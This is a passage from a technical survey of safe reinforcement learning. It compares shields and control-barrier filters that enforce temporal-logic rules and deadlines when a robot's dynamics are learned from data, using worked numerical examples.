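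In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare this method with two related ones, the barrier filter based on a backup manoeuvre and gatekeeper. Gatekeeper looks for the latest safe moment to switch to the backup controller instead of checking only the next interval. This helps a car that cannot stop before a crossing pedestrian reaches its lane but would pass well ahead of the pedestrian if it kept going. All three methods assume known dynamics and keep the state inside a fixed safe set.

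Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, replace the known dynamics with a world model, a neural network trained to predict what the agent will observe next. Before each action, the shield samples possible futures and counts how many stay safe for the next n steps. If too few do, a second policy, trained to avoid violations, takes over.

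The rule is a condition on single states, for example "no collision, and stopped whenever the light is red". To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the shield needs

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

sampled futures. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,060. The result also requires an accurate world model. In every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, a measure of how much they differ, must be at most ε²/(2n²), or 0.0000125 for a look-ahead of 20 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space.

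In the tests, the agent steered a simulated robot with continuous commands, using camera images. Over a million frames on one navigation task, it committed an average of between 9,354 and 13,937 violations, depending on which of three versions of the shield it used. A comparable learner that was penalised for violations but had no shield committed 24,996, roughly twice as many.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gets closer to a guarantee by using the structure of model predictive shielding. A Gaussian process learns the dynamics and predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each future step. The agent may act if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in a set that the backup controller can keep invariant. The designer must supply both the backup controller and this set, which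 requires considerable knowledge of dynamics that the method otherwise treats as unknown.

The method allows a small failure probability at each step and adds these up. With one in 10,000 per step, the stated guarantee for a run of 1,000 steps is a 90% chance of staying safe. But the ellipsoids are too small for this guarantee because their size comes from a formula for a single variable. With four variables, as in the pole-balancing test, an ellipsoid of that size misses about 0.8% of the likely states instead of 0.01%. The error doesn't matter if the only limit is one flat wall at one predicted moment, because only one direction is relevant. With several walls and up to 100 predicted steps, the probabilities add up, so the designer would need larger ellipsoids.

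The shielded agents committed no safety violations at the end of training, although some occurred early on, before the learned model was accurate. In the hardest task, which used a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the robot stayed upright, but the shield overrode the learning agent at every step.

| Method | Rule | Agent's inputs | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and Lahijanian | safe LTL, through an automaton | finite list | error bounds on learned dynamics |
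| Waga and colleagues | any safety automaton | finite list | learned automaton must match the system |
| Tappler and colleagues | safety rule in LTL for a limited number of steps | finite list | learned probabilities, without an error bound |
| Model predictive shielding | stay in a fixed set | continuous | known dynamics and a backup controller |
| Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) | condition on each state for the next n steps | continuous | world model must be accurate everywhere |
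| Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) | stay in a fixed set | continuous | accurate Gaussian process and a given backup controller |

The methods that handle continuous inputs are thus the ones without memory. Memory seems easy to add to the sampling method. A designer could run an automaton along each sampled future and count the futures in which the automaton reaches the trap state. The same sampling formula would apply. Recovery-based shielding would need more work, because a set that is safe in one automaton state may not be safe in the next.

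### What new data do to the winning region

In the boat example, the winning region grew as data arrived. The region never shrinks if every new error interval lies inside the old one, because no cell gains a possible successor and any strategy that worked before still works. Splitting a cell into smaller ones doesn't shrink the region either.

New data can shift a regression model's prediction as well as narrow its interval, so the new interval may not lie inside the old one. Suppose the model first puts the drift in a cell between 0.3 and 1.3 metres, then updates this to between 0.9 and 1.5. The new interval is narrower but allows a drift of 1.4 metres, which the old one excluded, so a winning cell could become losing while the boat is in it. If both intervals are correct, the true drift lies between 0.9 and 1.3 metres. A designer who keeps only this overlap ensures that winning cells stay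 winning.

Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, assume that part of the dynamics is known and learn the rest with a Gaussian process. Their error bound holds with certainty if the unknown part is as smooth as assumed. The system explores only inside the current safe region, and after each round the algorithm updates the grid, solves the safety game again and obtains the next region. They prove that the safe region does not shrink as data are added. The resulting controller offers a set of permitted inputs in each state and keeps the system safe indefinitely, so it can act as a shield. This result weakens Reed and Lahijanian's claim to be the first to give guarantees without a time limit for unknown continuous systems. Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues enforce a static safe set, but note that the same kind of grid also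 supports temporal-logic rules.

Recomputing everything after each round can be slow. For the satellite, computing the grid transitions took about 16 of the 17 hours, while computing the shield took less than five minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of cells, halving every cell width would raise those 16 hours to about 43 days. Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues save time by updating only the transitions near new data. That is harder with Reed and Lahijanian's regression, because retraining the neural network can change the predictions everywhere.

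Updates can also undermine a statistical guarantee. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate the states in which an agent can stay safe for N steps with high probability. The method uses a finite list of actions and assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. Its confidence bound applies to a set chosen before looking at the data. A search for the largest safe set tends to favour sets that look safer in the sample than they are, and repeated updates with the same data give more chances for this error. The researchers therefore describe their continually updated shield as a practical template and say that certifying it requires a separate argument. Fresh data for every update would avoid the problem, but the agent would have to collect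 them under the previous shield.

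## How model error and model updates affect a timed barrier

A barrier filter with learned dynamics requires only the rate at which the barrier function b changes, not a grid or a finite list of actions. However, a learned model gives that rate only approximately. If a rule has no deadline, the designer can usually compensate for the error by adding some extra distance. If it has a deadline, the error also uses up some of the available time, as does collecting the data that would reduce it.

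### The robust barrier condition

Suppose the true dynamics are

x' = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + d,

where f̂ and ĝ form the learned model and d is its unknown error, whose size is at most e(x). A time-varying barrier b(x,t) then changes at the rate

b' = ∇b·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + ∂b/∂t + ∇b·d.

The last term is lowest when the error points directly against the gradient, where it equals −‖∇b‖e(x). A filter that allows for this worst case enforces

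∇b·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + ∂b/∂t − ‖∇b‖e(x) ≥ −α(b).

As long as the error bound does not depend on u, the barrier condition is still a linear inequality in u, and the filter still solves a quadratic program. For the robot that sets its own speed towards a wall, with γ = 0.5 and an error of up to 0.2 m/s, the speed limit drops from 0.5d to 0.5d − 0.2, so the robot has to stop 0.4 metres before the wall.

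Lindemann and Dimarogonas already include such a term in their barriers for groups of robots with STL tasks. Each robot's dynamics contain an unknown part, such as the pull of another robot on a shared load, whose components are bounded by a known constant C. The barrier condition subtracts C times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. This gives a robust condition for deadlines, but the method fixes C in advance and does not use data to reduce it. It also requires g to be known exactly and the inputs to be unbounded.

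Some filters leave out the error term and tolerate a small violation. If the error lowers b' by at most ē and α(b) = γb, then b never falls below −ē/γ. This follows from a more general result by Wabersich and colleagues. For the robot above, this bound is 0.4 metres beyond the line, so the engineer could draw the line 0.4 metres in front of the wall. But this works only if the robot can still meet the condition outside the safe set. With a deadline barrier that assumes full speed, it can't, because once b is negative the condition requires the robot to catch up, and it is already driving as fast as it can.

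### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression, which Reed and Lahijanian used for their grid, can also supply e(x). Its prediction corrects the model, and the error bound is βσ(x), where σ(x) is the prediction's standard deviation and β is a chosen multiplier. For a single unknown quantity, β = 1.96 gives a bound that holds with 95% probability at any one state chosen in advance. But a trajectory passes through infinitely many states, and Wabersich and colleagues warn that this choice of β may not give a bound that holds at all of them at once.

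Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use a bound that holds for all states, all inputs and all numbers of data points N together, with probability at least 1 − δ. It has

β² = 2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ),

where η limits how strongly the unknown function can vary and κ measures how much N + 1 data points can reveal about it. With N = 100, δ = 0.05 and κ as low as 1, β is above 360, so the error bound is more than 180 times as wide as with β = 1.96. Wabersich and colleagues note that values of β that cover the whole function can be too conservative to use in practice. Engineers therefore often choose a smaller β and give up the formal guarantee.

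Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, construct a barrier that accounts for the uncertainty of a Gaussian process model and gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, sample a finite number of possible dynamics from the Gaussian process and compute the set of states the system could reach under them. They prove that a predictive controller based on this set is safe with high probability, and they designed it to avoid the conservatism of earlier methods.

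The engineer can learn only the error in b', as Castañeda and colleagues do, rather than the whole vector d. That error is a single number for each state and input. This approach also suits some timed barriers. If b is the time left minus the travel time, its gradient does not depend on the clock, so the same data remain useful throughout the task. When the filter switches to another target, the gradient changes, and the engineer needs either a second error model or a model of the full dynamics.

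### Errors in the input gain

So far, the error bound has not depended on the input. If ĝ is uncertain too, the error grows with the size of the command. With bounds e_f and e_g on the errors in f̂ and ĝ, the barrier condition loses

‖∇b‖(e_f + e_g‖u‖).

Suppose a robot's model predicts 1 m/s for each unit of command. Offsetting an error of 0.5 m/s in f̂ takes an extra half unit of command, which a stronger motor can supply. An error of 0.5 in ĝ halves the guaranteed effect of every unit, so a guaranteed speed of 1 m/s takes two units. If the error in ĝ reaches 1, the command might have no effect, and beyond 1 it might push the robot the wrong way, so even a stronger motor cannot guarantee progress.

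The barrier condition is also no longer linear in u, so Castañeda and colleagues replace the quadratic program with a second-order cone program, which can still be solved in real time. They prove that this program has a solution if, in at least one input direction, the predicted effect on b' exceeds its error bound. With a single input, the test is |w| > βσ_g, where w is the predicted effect of one unit of input and σ_g is its standard deviation.

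A learning agent's data may not satisfy this test. If the agent has only pursued its task, the data contain little about the inputs that would keep the system safe. Castañeda and colleagues therefore monitor the test continuously, and when the data are close to failing it, their controller briefly applies the safest input and records the response. They simulated a car with unknown mass and rolling resistance and a target speed of 24 m/s, following another car travelling at 14 m/s. The gap between the cars in metres must be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second. The following car starts 100 metres behind with no data and tests its brakes while it has plenty of room. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) likewise scales inputs in a safe direction to gather data when the model becomes too uncertain.

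Castañeda and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, but they assume that b is a valid barrier for the real system and that the test input can be as large as necessary. A real motor may be too weak to produce a test input that stands out from the measurement noise. Their barrier is also static. Under a deadline, a test input uses up time unless it points toward the goal.

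### A deadline with an uncertain speed

A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s is 6 metres from a goal that it must reach within 10 seconds. The model error can slow it by up to e metres per second, so its guaranteed speed towards the goal is 1 − e. With T for the deadline and D for the distance to the goal, a suitable barrier is

b(x,t) = T − t − D/(1 − e).

As in the work of Buyukkocak and colleagues, b is the time the robot has to spare, but here it is the worst-case value. Driving at full speed keeps b from falling regardless of the error, so the robust condition always has a solution while b ≥ 0.

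With e = 0.2 the trip takes at most 7.5 seconds, so the robot has at least 2.5 seconds to spare. With e = 0.5 it could take 12 seconds, so the filter cannot certify the task. The limit is e = 0.4, which leaves a guaranteed speed of 0.6 m/s, exactly enough to cover 6 metres in 10 seconds.

Even with e = 0.5, the robot can still hold its position, because half its top speed cancels the largest possible error. A static barrier around the robot's position remains valid for any e up to 1, because the robot only has to stop b from falling at the edge of the set and can use all its speed to do so. With a timed barrier, meeting the deadline takes 0.6 m/s of that speed, which leaves only 0.4 m/s for errors.

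This limit tightens while the robot waits. The largest error it can tolerate is

1 − D/(T − t),

which is 0.4 at the start, 0.25 after two seconds without progress, and zero after four. To save the task, new data must reduce the error bound faster than the clock lowers this limit.

Suppose a pause to collect data would cut e from 0.5 to 0.2. The trip would then take 7.5 seconds, so the pause may last at most 2.5 seconds. If the robot can collect the same data while driving towards the goal, learning may take up to 6.7 seconds, because the robot covers at least half a metre per second while it learns.

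Both figures assume that the data reduce the error along the whole route, but data usually reduce a Gaussian process's uncertainty only nearby. If the robot stands still and learns only about the first two metres, it needs up to 2.5 seconds to cross them and another 8 seconds for the remaining four metres. The total of 10.5 seconds is too long even without counting the pause. The reduction in e also cannot be known in advance, so when the robot starts to learn, the filter can guarantee that the robot will stay in a safe place, but not that it will reach the goal in time.

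Akella and Ames (2021), in *Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction*, calculated how large a disturbance a simulated Segway with a fixed controller could withstand and still satisfy a given rule. The bound was 0.89 for a rule that limits its tilt throughout, but only 0.01 for a rule that requires it to come within 0.25 of the target state within two seconds. In 1,000 random runs for each bound, the Segway always satisfied the corresponding rules.

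Much of this gap comes from the method of calculation. The deadline bound is the margin by which the undisturbed Segway meets the rule (0.2), divided by 2e², where e is Euler's number. The factor e² allows for deviations that grow exponentially for two seconds. If the controller kept deviations from growing, the bound would be 0.1, still only a ninth of the bound for the tilt rule. However, Akella and Ames assume a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for the controlled Segway, and no controller that brings it to rest at the target can meet this. The position's rate of change is the speed, which already brings the constant to 1, and damping raises it further. The bound that the formula supports is therefore lower than 0.01. It also shrinks quickly as the deadline gets longer, whereas the bound for the tilt rule holds for any length of time.

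### When the model changes during the task

A filter is recursively feasible if its program, once solvable, stays solvable at every later step. The barrier above gives the filter this property when the error bound is fixed, but the filter can lose it after a model update.

As with the grid-based shields, the old safe set remains valid if the new error set lies inside the old one at every state. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) proves this for static sets, and the same argument applies to a timed barrier if the clock is part of the state. The tighter bound usually also allows a larger safe set. If the robot is still 6 metres away after two seconds and e falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its time to spare rises from 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

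An update can also lower b. Suppose the bound rises from 0.2 to 0.3 at the same moment. The trip could now take 8.6 seconds with only 8 left, so b drops below zero and the program has no solution. As in the boat example, a shifted estimate can have the same effect even when it is more precise. Suppose the old estimate put the drift towards the goal between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s, and the new one puts it between −0.35 and −0.15. The worst case is now a headwind of 0.35 m/s, so the trip could take 9.2 seconds.

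Keeping only the overlap of the two intervals, as we did for grids, works just as well for a timed barrier, because it takes no time and never makes the worst case worse. Here the overlap is −0.2 to −0.15, so the trip still takes at most 7.5 seconds and b stays at 0.5.

However, the overlap is correct only if every interval is correct. The bound that Castañeda and colleagues use covers every N jointly, so with probability 1 − δ all successive intervals are correct, and so is their overlap. Many systems weaken this guarantee by refitting the Gaussian process's parameters with every batch of data, as the 2017 framework does. The overlap can also become wrong if the environment changes. For example, if someone switches on a fan, an interval that was correct a minute ago may now be wrong. An empty overlap proves that at least one interval is wrong, but a nonempty overlap can also be wrong.

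The designer can instead keep the old barrier and its error bound until a better barrier is ready. This too works under a time limit, because the old barrier already accounts for the time left. The filter should switch only if the robot is in the new safe set at the time of the switch, the same condition that applies when a shield's automaton changes state. If the robot is outside the new set but the data still fit the old bound, the filter can continue with the old barrier. If the data violate the old bound, the filter has no valid certificate. Its best option is then to send the robot to the goal at full speed, since the actual error may be smaller than the worst case.

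### Falling back while the filter recomputes

For static rules, the 2017 framework offers a more cautious option when the error bound isn't correct everywhere. If the bound is correct at all states where the barrier has a certain value, the system can stay inside the smaller set that those states enclose. Wabersich and colleagues describe a test in which a quadrotor used this framework while learning to fly up and down. When a fan near the ground was switched on, the quadrotor could crash if it kept relying on its old model. When the filter checked the model against incoming data, it detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor away from the fan until it had a new model.

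*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same retreat while the computer calculates a new safe set. For a quadrotor model with ten state variables, an update took about three hours when the problem was only split into three parts. Starting from the previous solution and refining a coarse grid as well reduced this to two minutes. When the computer also ran the flight simulation, updates took 206.6 seconds on average.

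A quadrotor that has to deliver a parcel within three minutes cannot wait out those 206.6 seconds, as it could if it only had to avoid collisions. A robot with a deadline also cannot retreat into a smaller safe set and wait there. In the robot example, the states with b ≥ 1 are those with at least one second to spare, and that spare time runs out unless the robot moves towards the goal. The edge of this set also moves along the whole route as the deadline approaches, so the error bound must be correct at every distance from the goal. A robot whose goal lies behind the fan has to go through the air near it, which the quadrotor can avoid.

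A backup controller raises the same problem. One that stops and stays put preserves the static rules but no longer guarantees the deadline. To guarantee the deadline, the controller has to drive to the goal, as in the filter by Zhang and colleagues, and the designer must ensure that it arrives on time for every error within the bound.

Model error makes a timed barrier harder to enforce when the prediction is long. Wabersich and colleagues' predictive filter plans a backup trajectory only through states where the model is sufficiently certain, and tightens every limit further with each predicted step. In a simulated quadrotor test, the limits at the last step of a 20-step plan were about 20% tighter than the originals, and the filter prevented ground contact in all 240 learning episodes. The tightening after i steps is 0.01 × (1 + r + … + r^(i−1)), where r was just under 1 in this test. With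 r = 1.1, it would reach 57% after 20 steps and more than 100% after 26, which leaves no permitted states. A short plan can be enough for a static rule, because it only needs to end somewhere the quadrotor can stay safely, but a plan for a deadline has to reach the goal, or at least a state from which another certificate guarantees arrival.

### How failure probabilities add up

As with Reed and Lahijanian's grid, an error bound that covers an entire fixed function, such as the friction of a floor, is either right or wrong for the whole run. Wabersich and colleagues show that with 95% confidence in the bound, a filter whose program always has a solution enforces a static rule forever with probability at least 95%. By the same reasoning, a robot that has to reach the goal within 10 seconds on every lap can meet all its deadlines with probability at least 95%, however many laps it drives.

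If the confidence applies to only one step, one lap or one model update, the failure probabilities add up, as in recovery-based shielding. A deadline limits the number of steps and therefore the total, but over an endless run the sum gives no guarantee. After 20 model updates, each with its own 95% interval, the 5% failure probabilities sum to 100%. The formula for β above avoids this by covering all future data sets in advance, which is one reason β is so large. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), which reports no safety violations in two simulated tests, suggests making its filter less conservative by constraining the failure probability over several steps together.

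More data cannot remove random disturbances that change on every run. Suppose each lap has its own constant headwind or tailwind, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. If the filter uses e = 0.2 and the agent spends all the spare time this allows, the robot is late whenever the headwind exceeds 0.2 m/s, which happens on 2.3% of laps. The chance of at least one late arrival is then about 50% after 30 laps.

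The designer could keep the total failure probability below 5% forever by allowing a smaller share of it on each successive lap. If lap k's share is proportional to 1/k², the first lap may fail with a probability of 3% and the tenth with 0.03%. But the error bound then has to grow from lap to lap, and from lap 31 it exceeds 0.4 m/s, the most that the deadline allows. Even a robot that always leaves immediately at full speed is late about once in 32,000 laps, so if it drives forever it will almost certainly be late at some point. A guarantee for endless laps requires a hard limit on the wind, for example 0.3 m/s, or a deadline that grows from lap to lap. Holding a position fails only if the wind exceeds 1 m/s, or ten standard deviations, which is too unlikely to matter in any realistic number of laps.

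## Temporal specifications enforced by barriers under learned dynamics

Few methods that combine barrier filters, temporal logic and learning fit a model of the dynamics to data. As of October 2026, the filters that use a fitted model appear to enforce only one part of the formula, the requirement to stay in a fixed safe set. The agent is rewarded for making the required visits, and for their order and repetition, but the filter does not enforce them. Other filters enforce deadlines and sequences of visits, but they require known dynamics, or at least a known limit on how far the dynamics can depart from a simple model.

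### What "unknown dynamics" can mean

A robot on a row of conveyor belts sets its speed u relative to the belt, so x' = u + d(x), where d(x) is the belt's speed at position x. Researchers use the term "unknown dynamics" for at least three situations that are very different for this robot.

If a designer knows only that no belt moves faster than 0.5 m/s, the filter always acts as if the belt runs against the robot at that speed, however long the robot has driven. Yüksel and colleagues treat their disturbance this way.

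A filter may instead estimate d from recorded motion. After a few metres, it may estimate that the belt adds 0.2 m/s to the robot's speed, give or take 0.05. It can then certify tasks that it could not certify under the original bound, but its guarantee depends on an estimate that changes during the run.

A controller can also work without either the bound or the estimate. It uses only the robot's position within a moving corridor, and pushes the robot back harder as it nears the edge.

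The word "learning" causes similar confusion. In some of the work below, a neural network learns the filter's parameters or a demonstration supplies the path, but the designer still has to know the dynamics f and g.

### Staying in a fixed set

Work on barriers with learned models has mostly addressed static safe sets. The last section described how Castañeda and colleagues keep the filter's program solvable by testing the inputs that matter for safety. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues take a similar approach in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (2024). They also prove that their controller never triggers infinitely many model updates in a finite time, and account for what happens between control steps. Enforcing a deadline would require a stronger result that limits the total time the updates take away from the task.

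Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, use a Gaussian process to predict a disturbance. The prediction's error bound holds with certainty under their assumptions, so no failure probabilities add up over time. They shrink the safe set by an amount that depends on this bound instead of adding a worst-case term to the barrier condition, and report that this makes it easier to keep the quadratic program solvable. They tested the method on a simulated Franka Emika robot arm.

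These methods guarantee only that the system stays in a set. Reed and Lahijanian add that many barrier methods for unknown systems find just one controller, which keeps the system in the set only for a limited time. A single controller doesn't give a learning agent the choice of inputs it needs.

### Ordered visits as a reward

Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, divide a formula between a filter and a reward. In their simulation, a wheeled robot must visit region 1 or 2, then region 3, and stay in a straight channel until it reaches region 3. An automaton tracks its progress. In each automaton state, the filter uses barriers to exclude the conditions that would lead to the trap state. Staying in the channel and not entering region 3 too early are therefore hard constraints, but making the visits is not. The agent earns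 a reward for getting closer to the next automaton state, and a Lyapunov function, which the quadratic program may override, pulls the robot towards the nearest suitable region.

The designer knows the robot's dynamics, but neither the designer nor the filter knows how the two obstacles move. The agent learns to avoid them from a reward for keeping its distance. With the barriers on, the robot never left the channel during training. In 20 test runs, the filter prevented all agents from leaving the channel. Agents trained with barriers succeeded more often in these runs, because the others had learned to escape the obstacles by leaving the channel. During training, however, agents without barriers kept farther from the obstacles because they had more room. A hard constraint on one part of a task can therefore make it harder to satisfy a part that the agent learns only from rewards.

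In the same simulation, the choice between the first two regions is made at run time. In one run without a learning agent, the nearer region lay outside the channel. The Lyapunov function pulled the robot towards it, but the barrier stopped the robot at the edge of the channel, where it stayed. In a similar situation, the trained agent turned round at the edge and went to the other region.

Li and Belta's general recipe for choices has a flaw. If the robot can avoid the trap state by satisfying any one of several conditions, the recipe builds the barrier from the condition with the smallest margin. Suppose the robot in the earlier two-bay example is parked in the middle of the left bay, and neither bay closes. Its margins are 1 for the left bay and −9 for the right. The recipe therefore builds the barrier from the right bay's condition, which forces the robot to leave the left bay and break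 the rule. Using the condition with the largest margin would avoid this.

Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, come closest to combining a full LTL formula with learned dynamics. Their systems follow

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x),

where the designer knows f and g, and a Gaussian process learns d while the agent trains. The formula has the form "always safe, and task". The filter enforces "always safe" with a barrier on a set that the designer supplies. The task can be any LTL formula without the operator "next", including one with visits that recur forever. An automaton keeps a record of which regions the agent still has to visit in the current round, and the agent earns rewards for completing them. Each automaton state has its own neural networks, so each network only has to learn one stage of the task.

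In one test, a cart balancing a pole must repeatedly visit two regions on its track. The cart must stay within 2.4 metres of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. The nominal model's physical constants are off by 30%. In the largest test, a simulated rover must visit ten sites near the Victoria Crater on Mars in order, return to its starting point and repeat the tour forever without entering the crater. Cai and Vasile report near-perfect success rates and better safety with the filter than without it. The filter and its training scheme raised the training time for the repeated rover tour from 22.7 to 40.4 hours.

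The safety guarantee holds with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. With δ = 5% and the cart's four variables, this probability is about 81%. The guarantee also requires the quadratic program to have a solution without slack. If slack is needed, Cai and Vasile can only bound how far the system leaves the safe set.

Their tests also go beyond the theory, which assumes an exact g and therefore an error d that does not depend on the input. In the single-pendulum test, the mass and length are off by 40%, and both determine how strongly the motor's torque affects the pendulum. If both are 40% too high, the model underestimates that effect by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The car-like robots have a 25% error in the constant that multiplies the acceleration command. These are errors in the input gain, which the last section described and which require a different program.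 The theorem therefore does not explain the filter's good results in simulation.

For the task, Cai and Vasile prove that the learned policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula in the limit, if the agent can determine the value of every action exactly. They acknowledge that real training stops earlier and may produce a worse policy. Their training scheme also treats every correction by the filter as a violation of the safety rule. A barrier condition can reject a safe action, as the cart example in the section on shields showed, so the scheme may steer the agent away from policies that satisfy the whole formula.

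The same division appears in other work. Yüksel and colleagues describe *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Zou and Li, 2023) as enforcing only safety constraints during learning. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that in two earlier systems combining barriers with learning for STL, the barriers guarantee only the "always" parts of the formula. One of these systems learns a probabilistic model and uses barriers to collect the data safely.

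### Enforced deadlines with known dynamics

Liu and colleagues enforce deadlines as hard constraints. They use a quadratic program as the last layer of a neural network, so that training can adjust the program's parameters. One network chooses initial parameters for each starting state, a second supplies the command that the program corrects, and a third adjusts how strict the barrier conditions are during the run. Training maximises a score that combines the formula's robustness with a measure of whether the program has a solution. An earlier version maximised only robustness, and training often stopped because the program became unsolvable.

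In the earlier example with deadlines of 5 and 14 seconds, the program eventually had no solution with γ = 1 but always had one with γ = 2. A network can learn to choose such parameters, but it learns them by simulating the system with known f and g. If the dynamics model changed during operation, the learned parameters might no longer suit it, and the engineer would have to retrain the network or leave a margin for the change.

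The method handles "always" and "eventually" with time windows, joined by "and", but not "until", "or" or nested temporal operators. *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025), which combines barriers with reinforcement learning, is also limited to formulas with a single temporal operator and conjunctions of such formulas.

A recorded demonstration allows more complex formulas. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, start from one trajectory s(t) that satisfies the formula with robustness ρ. If L limits how fast robustness can change with the trajectory, they use the barrier

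b(x,t) = ρ² − L²‖x − s(t)‖².

With ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, the system may deviate from the demonstration by up to half a metre at any time. The same argument justifies narrow tubes around a planned path. The filter was tested in simulation and on the Robotarium, a set of small robots at Georgia Tech.

Their proof defines the robustness of an elementary statement as the negative distance to the region where the statement is true. This distance is zero everywhere inside the region, so a successful demonstration would have ρ = 0 and the tube would have no width. A signed distance that is positive inside the region corrects this error.

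The demonstration replaces the planner, but the filter still needs f and g to keep the robot in the tube. The method also assumes unlimited inputs and at least as many inputs as state variables. Unlike a computed tube, a demonstration recorded on the real robot proves that the motors could follow the path at least once, though they may still be unable to bring the robot back from the edge of the tube.

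### Guarantees without a learned model

The broadest claim for systems with unknown dynamics comes from *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025), which does not fit a model. The method computes a tube for an STL formula and keeps the system in it with an explicit control law that does not depend on the dynamics. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, a later paper by the same researchers, notes that this law works only for fully actuated systems, whose inputs can push them in every direction independently. The law therefore does not cover cars or ordinary quadrotors.

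The robot on the conveyor belts shows how such a law can work. Let e be the robot's position in the corridor, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. A simple law is

u = −k·ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)), with k > 0.

With k = 1 m/s, the robot drives towards the centre at 1.1 m/s when e = 0.5, at 2.9 m/s when e = 0.9 and at 5.3 m/s when e = 0.99. The speed grows without limit as the robot nears the edge, so it eventually exceeds any fixed belt speed.

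A real robot has a top speed, and if that speed is 1 m/s, the robot cannot follow the law beyond e = 0.46. It will still stay in the corridor if the belt and the moving edge together never close the distance between the robot and the edge at more than 1 m/s. But then the designer must know a limit on the belt's speed, which the law was supposed to make unnecessary. No method can avoid this, because if nothing is known about the belts, they could be faster than the robot.

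An engineer could turn the control law into a filter by letting the agent act freely near the centre of the corridor and switching to the law near the edge. The filter would still confine the agent to one route, as the other tubes do.

Tubes may also cover recurrence. *Spatiotemporal Tubes for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks in Unknown Systems* (2024) cites a paper that, according to its title, uses tubes to control unknown systems under ω-regular specifications, a class that includes all of LTL. The method would not use a learned model, so it would not fill the gap for filters that do.

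*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) obtains a guarantee for a temporal-logic formula by checking controllers instead of filtering actions. The method starts with a controller, adds random deviations within fixed limits, and verifies that the resulting controller satisfies the formula with a certain probability. A learning agent may then choose the deviations within the same limits to improve performance. The method verifies the trained agent as well.

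The last step is necessary because an agent can use its freedom very differently from a random process. Suppose the agent may change a robot's speed by up to 0.1 m/s for 100 seconds. If it draws a new random change every second, the robot typically ends up about 0.6 metres off course. If it always chooses the maximum, the robot ends up 10 metres off. The final check can detect such behaviour, but the guarantee covers only the trained agent, whereas a filter must also protect the system during training.

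### The classes without an example

The table compares the barrier methods by class of rule. The middle column includes methods that assume a known limit on disturbances.

| Rule | Known dynamics or bounded disturbance | Model fitted to data | Missing ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a fixed set | enforced by many filters | enforced, for example by Castañeda and colleagues and by Cai and Vasile | none in principle |
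| One deadline or duration | enforced, for example by Lindemann and Dimarogonas and by Liu and colleagues | no clear example | guaranteed progress along the whole route |
| Ordered visits | order enforced by Li and Belta, visits and order by Büyükkoçak | rewarded by Cai and Vasile | barriers that still fit together after a model update |
| Nested time windows | enforced by Yüksel and colleagues, with some late arrivals | no clear example | travel-time bounds for later visits |
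| "Or", decided at run time | enforced by Yüksel and colleagues, with some late arrivals | no clear example | a rule for switching between alternatives when the model changes |
| Reaction to outside events | attempted by Gundana and Kress-Gazit, without a guarantee | no example among the systems above | readiness for the event under every model update |
| Recurrence without end | planned by Niu and Clark and by Zhou and colleagues | rewarded by Cai and Vasile | a ranking function that survives revision |

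A search of preprints published since June 2024 found no clear example of a barrier filter that enforces timed formulas with a fitted model, though a single search can miss work that uses different terms. The evidence of a gap is weaker for outside events and recurrence, because the table covers only the systems discussed so far. Other researchers may already have filled these gaps.

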